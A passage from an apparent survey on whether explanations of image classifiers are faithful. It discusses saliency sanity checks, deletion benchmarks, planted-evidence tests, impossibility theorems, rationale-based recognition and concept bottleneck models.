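A heat map can't explain a model if it would look the same for any other model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by erasing what a network had learned. They replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heat maps before and after. They tested Inception v3, trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes.

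Randomizing the model's weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. It hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomized many layers, the bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when the ranking also took the signs of the scores into account, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that visual inspection would have missed.

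In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could do no better than chance on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit's strokes, as if the networks had learned to recognise digits.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures may have produced these results. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so maps for a trained network and a random one might both highlight it, and both maps could be correct. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to something that a random one would not single out. In one task, they put two small photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label.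 Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this test, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, though the evidence is mostly example pictures from simple tasks. But for an ordinary photograph of one bird, the method's map still couldn't be used to tell whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but think it may be too weak for choosing between methods.

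Passing the weight-randomization test is not enough to show that a heat map matches what the model used. A program that used the network's weights only to generate random dots would pass, since new weights would produce new dots. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomizing the weights of its model, HiT, greatly changed the heat maps, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

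### Removing the highlighted pixels

Deletion tests apply erasure, the test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, to heat maps. A program removes pixels in order of rank, starting from the top or bottom, and records how quickly the label's score falls.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) uses both orders to evaluate its own method, BiCAM. The test divides each picture into 196 patches and sets them to zero one at a time. The faithfulness score is the area under the curve when the least important patches go first, minus the area when the most important go first. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382 and the closest competing method, AGCAM, scored 0.369. But when the most important patches went first, the model's score fell slightly faster with AGCAM's ranking, so a test with only that order would have put AGCAM ahead.

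The usual objection to deletion is that the output may change only because the picture looks unnatural, as with the bird that had a grey smear for a back. Comparing several maps on the same model doesn't remove the problem, because different maps leave holes of different shapes.

One reply is to retrain the network on the altered pictures, so that the holes are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. For each attribution method, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test picture, trained new networks from scratch, and measured their accuracy. If a method had found the informative pixels, accuracy should have fallen further than after random removal. Many popular methods did no better than random removal. The exceptions were VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine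 gradients from many noisy copies of a picture.

Retraining solves one problem but introduces another, because the new network isn't the one that the map explained. Suppose the original network relied only on the blue back, and the map correctly highlighted it. After researchers remove the back from every picture, a new network can learn to use the orange breast and be just as accurate. The map would then fail the test even though it was faithful. The test measures whether the highlighted pixels contain information that the rest of the picture lacks, not whether the original model used them.

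Another reply is to make the altered pictures realistic, for instance with an image generator, as Ding and colleagues did when they edited the concepts named in an explanation. The pictures are then less strange, but the generator may also change other things, making it unclear why the label changed.

Newer models create the opposite problem. *HiLRP* (2026) points out that some are so robust to missing regions that removing an important one barely changes the score, so an accurate map does no better on the test than a poor one. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran into this difficulty with faithfulness correlation, a common score that compares the attributions of randomly chosen features with the change in output from altering those features. They applied 13 methods to eight models, and all the average scores lay between −0.072 and 0.085, where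 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores for single pictures varied far more than the averages, and a statistical test found no evidence that any method was better than another (p = 0.57).

The settings may partly explain the poor result. Each trial altered only 224 features, about the number of pixels in one row of the picture, and each picture had 20 trials instead of the usual 100. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings.

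### Evidence that researchers planted

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by arranging in advance what the model has to use. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, reassigned the labels of pictures and added a feature, such as a watermark, that indicated the new label. A model that is accurate on new pictures must rely on the added feature, so a faithful map should highlight it. Zhou and colleagues tested heat maps, attention weights and models that select parts of a text as their reasons, and found deficiencies in all three.

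*FunnyBirds* (2023), by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, uses computer-generated birds whose parts a program can remove one by one. A bird without a beak has ordinary background where the beak was, instead of a grey square. The change in the model's output after each removal estimates that part's importance, and this estimate can be compared with the explanation. The researchers evaluated 24 combinations of models and explanation methods, and none was strong in every respect.

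Tests with planted evidence still assume that an accurate model uses the intended evidence, as DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes in its online catalogue of evaluation methods. This assumption is safest when the data contain only one clue, but they sometimes contain more. A network might need only one letter of a planted watermark, and a map that highlighted just that letter would score lower even though it was faithful. Removing single parts, as *FunnyBirds* does, also brings back the redundancy problem, since a part can score zero because the model could use another part instead.

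DFKI's catalogue distinguishes planted evidence from evidence marked by hand, which can test only whether an explanation is plausible. The Pointing Game is a popular test that uses hand-marked evidence. A method scores a point if the brightest pixel of its map falls inside a box around the object. If a model relied on a watermark in the corner, a faithful map would fail the test.

The pointing game is also easier than it looks. In the pictures that Nishankar and colleagues used, the boxes were so large that a random pixel fell inside 61% of the time. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three models, but when the researchers measured the share of the map's total brightness inside the object's exact outline, it scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on those models. No method scored above 0.60 on this measure for any model.

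### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods cannot be guaranteed to answer some of the questions people use them for. The theorem concerns questions about what the model would do if a feature were slightly different, such as whether a brighter watermark would raise the score for "horse".

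It applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions φⱼ add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = F(x) − average of F over the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that sums a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

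There are also two assumptions about the setting. The baseline must include values outside the small range of interest to the user around the picture, as a black picture normally does. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line behaviour outside it, as neural networks of moderate size are.

An example with one feature shows the main idea. Let b be the brightness of a watermark, with b = 0 as the baseline and b = 0.8 in the photograph. Here are three possible models:

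| Model | Score at b = 0 | Score at b = 0.8 | Effect of a slightly brighter watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.8 | Score rises |
| Rises to 1 at b = 0.6, then falls | 0 | 0.8 | Score falls |
| Rises to 0.8 at b = 0.6, then stays level | 0 | 0.8 | No change |

Since there is only one feature, every complete method must give it 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 in all three cases, so the user cannot tell from the attribution which of these models produced the score. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend the construction to models with many features. For any local behaviour and any attribution value, they can find a model that has both.

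They state the result in terms of a hypothesis test, meaning any rule for getting from the attributions to a yes-or-no answer about the model. Sensitivity is the rule's probability of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is its probability of giving a negative answer when the behaviour is absent, each taken for the worst model in the class. For every such rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

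Random guessing already achieves equality, so without knowing more about the model, a user can't be sure that reading the attributions is better than guessing.

The proof covers a worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, three of them made up of pictures. They used each method to predict either whether raising a feature would raise the output or whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on pictures.

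The theorem also covers groups of features, so moving from pixels to regions doesn't guarantee a reliable map. But the picture experiments treated each pixel as a feature, and people rarely want to know about a single pixel. A map that is unreliable for single pixels could still correctly show that the lower left corner matters.

Despite the theorem, attributions still divide the credit correctly by their own definitions, and they can also be used to answer the local questions if the model is linear. Plain gradients, which aren't complete, are reliable for sufficiently small changes, and in the example above they would be 1, −1 and 0. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model is sensitive to ten watermark pixels, with no false alarms and more than a 90%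 chance of detecting the effect, provided the output can't change faster than the input.

### The watermark on the horse photographs

The theorem may seem hard to reconcile with the best-known success of heat maps, which was revealing that the horse classifier relied on a watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) reported this finding. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to unintended cues from its questioners.

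They computed the maps with LRP, and for many horse pictures the relevance was concentrated on the text in the corner. They also used a program to group similar maps, so that no one had to look through thousands of them to notice the pattern. The accuracy figures hadn't exposed the problem, because the test photographs had the same watermark.

The map suggested that the classifier might rely on the watermark, and the researchers tested this by editing pictures to remove or add it. The evidence came from the edited pictures, not the map, but the map let the researchers test one region instead of every possible one. The theorem doesn't rule out this use, since it limits only what one can conclude from the attributions alone.

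The problem was also easy to see in this case, because the watermark was compact and lay well away from the horse. A heat map would have been much harder to interpret if the classifier had relied on the grass under the horse or the colour of its coat.

### Do the methods work on vision transformers?

Much of the evidence above comes from convolutional networks, which analyse a picture by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Many current models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. By the last layer, the model's representation of one patch may therefore contain information from anywhere in the picture.

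Nishankar and colleagues ranked ten methods by their Pointing Game scores on each of eight models. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings. Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.98 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to 0.55 on one version of EfficientViT, which is lower than the score from choosing a pixel at random.

They also explain why Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, fails on transformers where every patch attends to every other. In these models it divides by a quantity that can pass through zero, so a tiny change to the picture can completely change the map. Its average instability score was 17.2 on one such transformer, compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50, although a few extreme pictures account for most of the 17.2.

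*HiLRP*, published in September 2026, compares 14 earlier methods on ten models and finds that each method fails on at least one model family. It agrees that Grad-CAM does worse than chance on EfficientViT but gives a different reason, which is that the model has no final grid for Grad-CAM to use. Nishankar and colleagues checked this and found a 7-by-7 grid. They attribute the failure to the grid's values, which are much more uniform than in other transformers. Their account seems more likely because they measured both the grid and its values.

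Some older methods can't run on the new models. For example, AttnLRP, an adaptation of LRP, has rules for standard attention but not for the variants that many recent transformers use. *HiLRP* proposes a version of LRP that covers those variants.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) presents VTRACE, which traces a vision-language model's answers back to parts of the picture. On MMStar, a set of questions about images, VTRACE did better than seven other methods in tests that add or remove the highlighted parts. In one deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 0.344 on correctly answered questions, against 0.380 for the runner-up. In an insertion test, where higher is better, it scored 0.603 when the model was right and 0.591 when the model was wrong. VTRACE therefore comes close, on this measure, to meeting Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement that an explanation should work for mistakes too.

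But the reported successes of BiCAM, HiLRP and VTRACE all come from the papers that proposed them, and BiCAM and VTRACE did well on removal scores, to which the masking objection also applies. The independent comparison by Nishankar and colleagues found no method that was best in every respect. For now, anyone who uses a heat map should test the method on the type of model they are explaining, preferably with planted evidence.

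### Models that add up their own heat maps

Another approach is to build a model that has to use its attributions. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that most attribution methods rationalize a prediction after the model has made it. Their own networks, called PiNets, first compute a coefficient πⱼ for every pixel and then obtain the prediction from a simple sum:

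y = a + Σⱼ πⱼ(x) zⱼ

Here a is a constant and zⱼ is the value of pixel j or another feature people can understand. The map of coefficients is the explanation. As with the bond energies in the pattern-theory diagrams, no one needs to estimate how much each pixel added to the sum.

Lobet and Chiaromonte tested PiNets on detecting triangles in generated pictures of triangles, squares and circles. They trained 30 networks of each type. The standard version was accurate and mostly highlighted the triangles, although it had learned only from yes-or-no labels. With extra training techniques, its maps were about as good as Grad-CAM's when each method used its best brightness threshold, and better without a threshold. Training with just 25 correct maps improved the results further.

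One variant had a poorly designed decoder, the part of the network that produces the coefficients. It was also very accurate, but its maps looked like random noise. According to Lobet and Chiaromonte, the earlier layers had already computed the answer and passed it through the coefficients, which only had to add up to the right total. The explanation recorded the final sum exactly but did not show what in the picture had led to the answer.

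A sensible-looking map can hide the same problem, because each coefficient πⱼ(x) depends on the whole picture, not only on pixel j. Lobet and Chiaromonte describe a model that highlights a cat because it detects a litter box. Every highlighted pixel belongs to the cat and enters the sum, but the model might not have highlighted the cat without the litter box.

Lobet and Chiaromonte check whether the model relies on evidence outside its map by multiplying the picture by the map, which blacks out whatever the model did not highlight, and running the model again. If the model depends on something that was blacked out, such as the litter box, its answer may change. Accuracy dropped sharply for the variant with noisy maps. Averaging ten networks gave the smallest and most consistent drops, and the average of several PiNets still has the form of a single sum. Lobet and Chiaromonte consider the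 test only a partial check and leave a full study of how much the maps depend on context to later work.

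## Does the cited background knowledge play any part in the decision?

Heat maps concern only the provenance evidence. They can't show whether the kingfisher model used the general fact printed under its picture.

A background fact can enter a recognition system at inference, when the system computes the label for a particular picture. In Aakur's video system, for example, the strengths of ConceptNet's assertions are part of the score that selects the label. Developers can also use the fact in training to adjust the network's weights, then run the network without it. Or the fact may be available only to the explainer, the program that writes the explanation after the label is chosen.

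An explanation can read the same whether or not the cited fact played a part in the decision. To find out whether it did, someone has to change the fact and see whether the label changes.

| Where the fact enters | Change it and run the same photograph again | Change it, retrain the model and run the photograph again |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Label may change | Label may change |
| Training | Label stays | Label may change |
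| Explainer only | Label stays, sentence changes | Label stays, sentence changes |

As with input features, an unchanged label doesn't prove that the fact played no part. Retraining can also change a label by chance, so testing knowledge used in training takes several training runs with each version of the fact.

### Sentences written to suit the label

In the bird system that Hendricks and colleagues built in 2016, the general knowledge is in the explainer, which writes a sentence from the image and the predicted species. According to *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), the system's text generator learned from descriptions of images and was also rewarded during training for including information specific to the class. The reward came from a separate network, a sentence classifier that tried to identify the species from the sentence.

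The sentence classifier receives the words but not the photograph, so it can reward details that the photograph doesn't show. Suppose a kingfisher has turned its head so that its bill is out of view. "This bird has a blue back" is true of the picture but gets a low reward because it could equally describe a blue jay. "This bird has a blue back and a long bill" gets a higher reward because it identifies the species better. Training on people's descriptions should discourage false details, but it only partly helps here, because most photographs of kingfishers show the bill and most descriptions mention it. A generator given the label can therefore guess "long bill" and usually be right.

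In 2018, Hendricks and colleagues added a phrase-critic, a network that scores how well the phrases in a candidate sentence match the image. They trained it partly on phrases with a deliberately wrong attribute, such as the wrong colour. If a bird's bill is out of view, the critic should give "long bill" a low score, and the system can choose another sentence.

This makes the sentence more likely to be true of the photograph, but not more faithful to the classifier's decision. The critic compares the words with the image and doesn't check them against how the classifier arrived at "kingfisher". If the photographer's watermark had determined the label, the critic would still accept "blue back", because the bird's back is blue. The generator is also unlikely to produce a sentence about the watermark, since people who describe birds don't mention watermarks.

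### Separate attention for answering and explaining

PJ-X, the pointing and justification model that Park and colleagues built, makes it possible to compare the regions behind an answer with the regions behind its explanation. It answers questions about pictures or names the activity in them. One network turns the picture into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each with a list of features fₙ. The answering part gives every cell a score sₙ, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and predicts the answer from the weighted sum of the features, together with the question if there is one:

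αₙ = exp(sₙ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

v = Σₙ αₙ fₙ

The explaining part then uses the picture, the question and the predicted answer to compute a second set of weights for the same grid. A text generator uses the new weighted sum to write a justification one word at a time. The answer is already fixed when this begins, so neither the new weights nor the text can influence it.

The researchers collected two sets of explanations from people. ACT-X covers 18,030 pictures of 397 activities, with three explanations for each picture. VQA-X, in its 2018 version, has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 pairs of questions and answers. The people who wrote the explanations saw the correct activity or answer and completed a sentence ending in "because". PJ-X therefore learned the reasons people give for an answer they have been told.

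In one picture, a bear was swimming, but PJ-X answered that it was eating and gave the reason "Because it is hungry and likes food". Hunger isn't visible in a photograph, and bears in general like food, so this is a semantic justification. The text generator had received the word "eating", which is enough to explain the sentence.

Another mistake is harder to interpret. When asked "Should we stop?" at a red light, PJ-X answered "no" and wrote that the light was green. Park and colleagues think this suggests that the model mistook the red light for a green one. They could be right, but a generator that has learned what people say about traffic lights might write the same sentence after any "no" to this question. In the 2016 version, 29.7% of the explanations for VQA-X validation pictures were also exact copies of training sentences, compared with 0.66% for ACT-X. Park and colleagues suggest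 that this happened because VQA-X had too little variety, with only one explanation for each training example.

On VQA-X, the rank correlation between the two maps was 0.46, where 1 would mean that they ranked the cells identically. Park and colleagues call this high alignment, but some regions could still have mattered for the sentence and not for the answer.

They don't directly compare the two maps for ACT-X, but they compared each one with regions that people had marked as evidence. In the 2018 version, the correlation with people's regions was 0.39 for the explanation map and 0.01 for the answer map. Someone who saw just the explanation map would conclude that the classifier relied on much the same regions as a person would, but the answer map doesn't support this. Even the answer map is imperfect evidence, because a high attention weight doesn't prove that a region was important.

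Park and colleagues conclude that learning to write explanations improves a model's ability to point to evidence. Their figures support this for the explanation map, but the effect on the answer map was less consistent. In one experiment, they let the training on explanations also adjust the answering part. The answer map's correlation with people's regions barely changed on VQA-X, from 0.228 to 0.229. It rose from 0.137 to 0.281 on VQA-HAT, an older collection in which people had unblurred the parts of a picture they needed. For ACT-X, the answering and explaining parts trained together from the start, yet the answer map still had almost nothing in common with people's regions.

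### Describing a model's outputs with Wikipedia categories

Concept induction puts background knowledge to a different use. It searches for a general concept that describes one group of examples and not another. Let P be the positive examples, N the negative ones, and O the background knowledge in a formal language. The task is to find a concept C such that

O implies C(p) for every p in P, and O does not imply C(n) for any n in N

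If no concept meets both conditions, the program returns the best approximations. To explain a classifier, we could let P be the pictures it labelled "kingfisher" and N the pictures it labelled "sparrow". The program might then return "birds that eat fish".

The same search can label a hidden unit, one of the small components inside a neural network. P would then be the pictures that activate the unit strongly, and N those that don't. The resulting label is only a hypothesis, since "birds that eat fish" and "things near water" might fit the same pictures equally well. To test it, researchers need to check that new pictures showing the concept activate the unit and that new pictures without it don't. Even a label that passes describes only what the unit responds to, and the unit might have no effect on the output.

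Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, tried concept induction with about 1.86 million concepts from Wikipedia's category system. They made 45 pairs of picture groups, such as eight pictures of bedrooms and eight of parks. Their program, ECII, took the names that human annotators had given the objects in each picture, linked them to Wikipedia categories, and returned seven concepts that fitted the first group better than the second.

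The researchers showed 296 people pairs of such lists and asked them to choose the more accurate one. Participants chose lists written by humans over ECII's lists 87% of the time. They also chose ECII's lists 87% of the time over lists that ECII had produced after the researchers shuffled the two groups together.

These are respectable results for ECII, but the experiment used no classifier. The two groups stood for the outputs of a hypothetical one. Participants could judge whether a list described the pictures, but there was no decision process for the list to be faithful to. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test how well ECII explains differences in data.

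A second experiment used a real classifier, a logistic regression that assigned scenes to categories from the names of the objects in them. Widmer and colleagues report that ECII could explain its errors, though less well than people could. Again, only the explainer used the Wikipedia hierarchy. Suppose ECII summarised a group of errors as "furniture". The classifier had inputs for beds and chairs but nothing that connected them as furniture. If it had learned similar weights for both, "furniture" would be a fair summary of its behaviour, but someone would have to check the weights to know.

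### Rules that shorten an explanation

Some explanations come with a proof. A formal abductive explanation is a minimal set of the input's features that guarantees the output, so that the guarantee would fail if anyone left out a feature. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, define it as follows. Let τ be the classifier, v the input and c its output. A set of features X explains the output if

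for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then τ(x) = c

"Every input" includes combinations that never occur in reality, such as a husband who has never married. Yu and colleagues therefore add background knowledge φ, in the form of rules about which features go together, and require the guarantee only for inputs that satisfy it:

for every input x that satisfies φ: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then τ(x) = c

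Using background knowledge makes an explanation easier to satisfy, so the explanation can be shorter. Suppose two classifiers receive only two features, whiskers and fur. Classifier A outputs "cat" when both are present, and classifier B outputs "cat" when whiskers are present, with or without fur. The background rule is that whiskers imply fur.

| Whiskers | Fur | Does the rule allow it? | Classifier A | Classifier B |
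|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Cat | Cat |
| Yes | No | No | Not a cat | Cat |
| No | Yes | Yes | Not a cat | Not a cat |
| No | No | Yes | Not a cat | Not a cat |

Without the rule, A's explanation for an animal with both features is "whiskers and fur", and B's is "whiskers". With the rule, both are "whiskers", because the rule excludes the only row in which the classifiers differ.

The shorter explanation of A is correct in that whiskers guarantee the label for every animal allowed by the rule that whiskers imply fur. But that rule is only in the explainer. A checks for fur every time, so it would no longer output "cat" if a vet shaved a cat and left its whiskers.

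Yu and colleagues give a similar example with a decision list, a classifier that tries its rules in order. It predicts people's incomes, first checking whether the person is married and, if not, whether the person is a man who isn't a husband. For a separated man who lives outside a family, it predicts an income below $50,000, and the explanation cites his marital status, relationship and sex. A rule about the data, that men with the relationship "not in family" are separated, shortens the explanation to relationship and sex. This removes marital status, the feature the classifier checks first.

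The shortened explanation can even consist of a feature that counts against the output. Yu and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs 1 if at least two of three features are present. Suppose the features are a blue back, a long bill and water in the picture, and the output 1 means "kingfisher". A photograph shows the back and the bill but no water. Suppose also that, under the background rules, every picture without water has both a blue back and a long bill, perhaps because all such pictures in the collection are of kingfishers in a museum. "No water" then guarantees the label and is a valid explanation by itself, although the classifier treats the absence of water as evidence against a kingfisher.

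In their experiments, Yu and colleagues used 62 versions of 24 datasets, all of them tables and not pictures. They had a program extract rules from the training data, and on average the rules were over 99% accurate on other data. These are the average sizes of the smallest explanations for "adult", a set of census records used to predict income:

| Type of model | "Why" explanation without rules | With rules | "Why not" explanation without rules | With rules |
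|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Binarized neural network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

A "why not" explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the output if they had other values. Background rules make these explanations longer. In the income example, changing marital status alone would change the prediction, but a married man who is "not in family" would break the rule, so the relationship feature has to change too. Yu and colleagues prefer the longer version because it describes a person who could exist.

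Applying the rules also changed how other explanation methods scored. An explanation from SHAP or LIME counted as correct if its features guaranteed the output. For decision lists, the share of correct explanations rose from 49% to 92% for SHAP and from 6% to 31% for LIME once the rules applied. The models and explanations were the same, but the rules excluded many of the inputs that would have served as counterexamples. The higher figures are reasonable for people who care only about realistic inputs, though they don't mean that the explanations describe the computation more accurately.

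Yu and colleagues' program can also list the rules that an explanation depends on. It finds them by removing the rules one at a time and keeping only those required for the guarantee. The explanation of classifier A could then read, "Whiskers guarantee the label, provided that every animal with whiskers has fur." This cites the background fact without implying that the classifier used it.

### Training a network to agree with experts

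Background knowledge can also shape the model itself. In *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*, Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2021) present a training method that penalises a network when the reasons for its output differ from those of experts. They applied it to photographs of building façades in four styles: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. Art historians had drawn up a graph linking each style to its typical elements, such as horseshoe arches for Hispanic-Muslim buildings.

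A detector finds 14 kinds of element in the photograph, and a small second network predicts the style from how many of each the detector found and how confident it was. SHAP then estimates how much each element contributed to each style. Let S be this contribution, and let K be 1 if the graph links the element to the style and −1 if it doesn't. The misattribution is

β = max(0, −K × S)

β is zero when the network and the experts agree on the direction of an effect. In one of the paper's examples, the detector found a trefoil arch with low confidence, and the arch contributed 0.04 to "Renaissance". The experts link trefoil arches to Gothic buildings only, so β is 0.04. If the building was Renaissance, the linear version of the method would multiply the detector's training error for that arch by 1 + β, or 1.04. The exponential version would multiply it by e^β, which is also about 1.04.

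This is a rather indirect use of the graph. The penalty makes the detector's errors on the arch count more in training, but it doesn't train the second network to stop associating trefoil arches with the Renaissance. It also doesn't cover elements that the detector didn't find, which made the largest contributions in the same example. A broken pediment is typical of Baroque, and its absence contributed 0.14 to "Renaissance" and −0.16 to "Baroque".

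Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues measured disagreement by counting the links on which the network's attributions and the expert graph differed. The score was 0.93 without the penalty. Of the four versions of the penalty, two lowered the score, to 0.55 and 0.69, but the two exponential versions raised it, to 1.16 and 1.09. The exponential versions were also the most accurate, at 88.6%, compared with 86.8% without the penalty. Training with expert knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's attributions will resemble the expert graph.

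A close resemblance doesn't prove that the graph had any influence, either. With a better detector and no penalty, the disagreement fell from 0.93 to 0.86. The graph alone was a poor classifier, since a program that just added up the detected elements typical of each style was right only 54.79% of the time. Much of the trained network's accuracy therefore came from weights it had learned, not from links in the graph.

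The network uses the graph only during training, so deleting the link between horseshoe arches and the Hispanic-Muslim style afterwards would not change any prediction. An explanation that cites this link may describe what the network learned, but only comparing the network with others trained without the link could show whether the link made a difference.

### Rationales that help to choose the label

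More recent work on object recognition uses the stated reasons to compute the output. In *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference*, Rasekh, Ranjbar and Gottschalk (2025) use CLIP, which represents pictures and text as vectors and compares them. Their program picks several rationales, such as "large round eyes" and "furry body", from a preset list, then computes the category from the picture and the rationales together.

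Two earlier methods put the category and the rationale into a single sentence of the form "A photo of a cat because there is a furry body" and had CLIP compare it with the picture. Rasekh and colleagues doubt that CLIP's text encoder handles the word "because" properly. As a test, they checked whether the resulting probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule. For a picture x, category c and rationale r, this ratio should be 1:

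P(c | x) P(r | c, x) / [P(r | x) P(c | r, x)]

In the setting with the most even probabilities, the ratio was between 4.3 and 5.7 for the "because" sentences and between 1.004 and 1.011 for the new method. The new method's result is less impressive than it looks, because the ratio is close to 1 whenever all four probabilities come from nearly even distributions. With the most uneven probabilities, the new method's ratio was between 1.9 and 25.8, but still better than the older approach's.

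The new method's formula makes it easy to see what the rationales do. If x, c and r₁ to r_M are the vectors for the picture, the category and the M chosen rationales, the score for a category comes to

score(c) = (c·x + c·r₁ + … + c·r_M) / |x + r₁ + … + r_M|

Rasekh and colleagues also include a geometric projection, but it doesn't alter this score. The denominator is the same for every category, so the choice depends on the sum in the numerator. The term c·x measures how well the category matches the picture. The other terms measure how well it matches the rationales as text, so they reflect background knowledge in CLIP's weights, such as an association between cats and large round eyes. In an invented example, the picture term is 0.25 for "cat" and 0.27 for "fox", and the only rationale adds 0.70 for "cat" and 0.60 for "fox". "Cat" wins by 0.95 to 0.87, although the picture alone favoured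 "fox".

In this method, the cited rationales do play a part in the decision, but the category also helps to choose the rationales. For each candidate rationale, the program multiplies the rationale's probability given the picture by the probability of the best category given the picture and the rationale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that CLIP gives "pointed ears" a probability of 0.5 and "large round eyes" 0.4, but the best category gets 0.4 with the ears and 0.7 with the eyes. The products are 0.20 and 0.28, so the program picks the eyes, although the ears matched the picture better. A reader might read "large round eyes" as an observation about the picture, when the program chose it partly because it made "cat" more certain.

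After training on six picture collections, the new method got both the category and the rationales right more often than the two older methods on all six. On the collection with ImageNet's categories, it scored 12.6%, compared with 4.8% and 7.0%. But adding up all the pictures with the correct category, whether or not the rationales were right, gives 41.5% for the new method on this collection and 60.3% and 56.4% for the older ones. By this measure, the new method was behind both older methods on four of the six collections. The rationales, or the way the method combines them with the picture, may well be changing labels for the worse.

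Rasekh and colleagues judge the rationales by how well they match a list that an object detector produced under human supervision. This tests whether the rationales are true of the picture, not whether they affected the label. For a single picture, the formula lets someone check the effect directly by leaving out the term for "large round eyes" and seeing whether "cat" is still the top label. The prompts in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* also have a model choose a rule before it gives the label, but a multimodal language model doesn't expose a sum that the rule could be removed from.

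## Do models that decide through named concepts explain themselves faithfully?

In Rasekh and colleagues' method, the score depends on both the cited rationales and a direct comparison between the picture and the category. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts named concepts, such as "blue back" and "long bill", and computes the label from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea and showed that deep networks can work this way without losing much accuracy.

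### From picture to concepts to label

The model has two parts. A concept predictor g turns the picture x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and a label predictor f turns the scores into a label ŷ:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Training requires pictures annotated with the concepts as well as the label. Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They also used 36,369 knee X-rays, for which the model graded arthritis from ten clinical findings such as bone spurs.

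They compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts from pictures, and f to predict the label from the true concepts. Sequential training teaches g in the same way, but f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise

label error + λ × concept error

where a small λ lets the model give up some concept accuracy for better labels. With joint training, the bird model named the wrong species for 19.9% of the test pictures, compared with about 24% for independent and sequential training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, the concept models did at least as well as the ordinary one.

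A user can also correct a concept score by hand and have f compute the label again. For example, a radiologist who recognizes that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that score and see the new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the true concept values. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the root mean square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

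### What the bottleneck guarantees

The label depends on the picture only through the concept scores, so two photographs with identical scores get the same label. This is an advantage over a network that predicts the concepts and the label in parallel, where changing the score for "long bill" would not change the label.

If f is a weighted sum, as it was for the birds, anyone can also calculate how much each concept contributed, as with the bond energies in Aakur's video system. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) does this for a photograph of a Baltimore oriole. Thirty-eight concepts contributed to the label, and the top three made up only about 17% of the total, so an explanation listing just those three would be accurate but leave out most of the sum.

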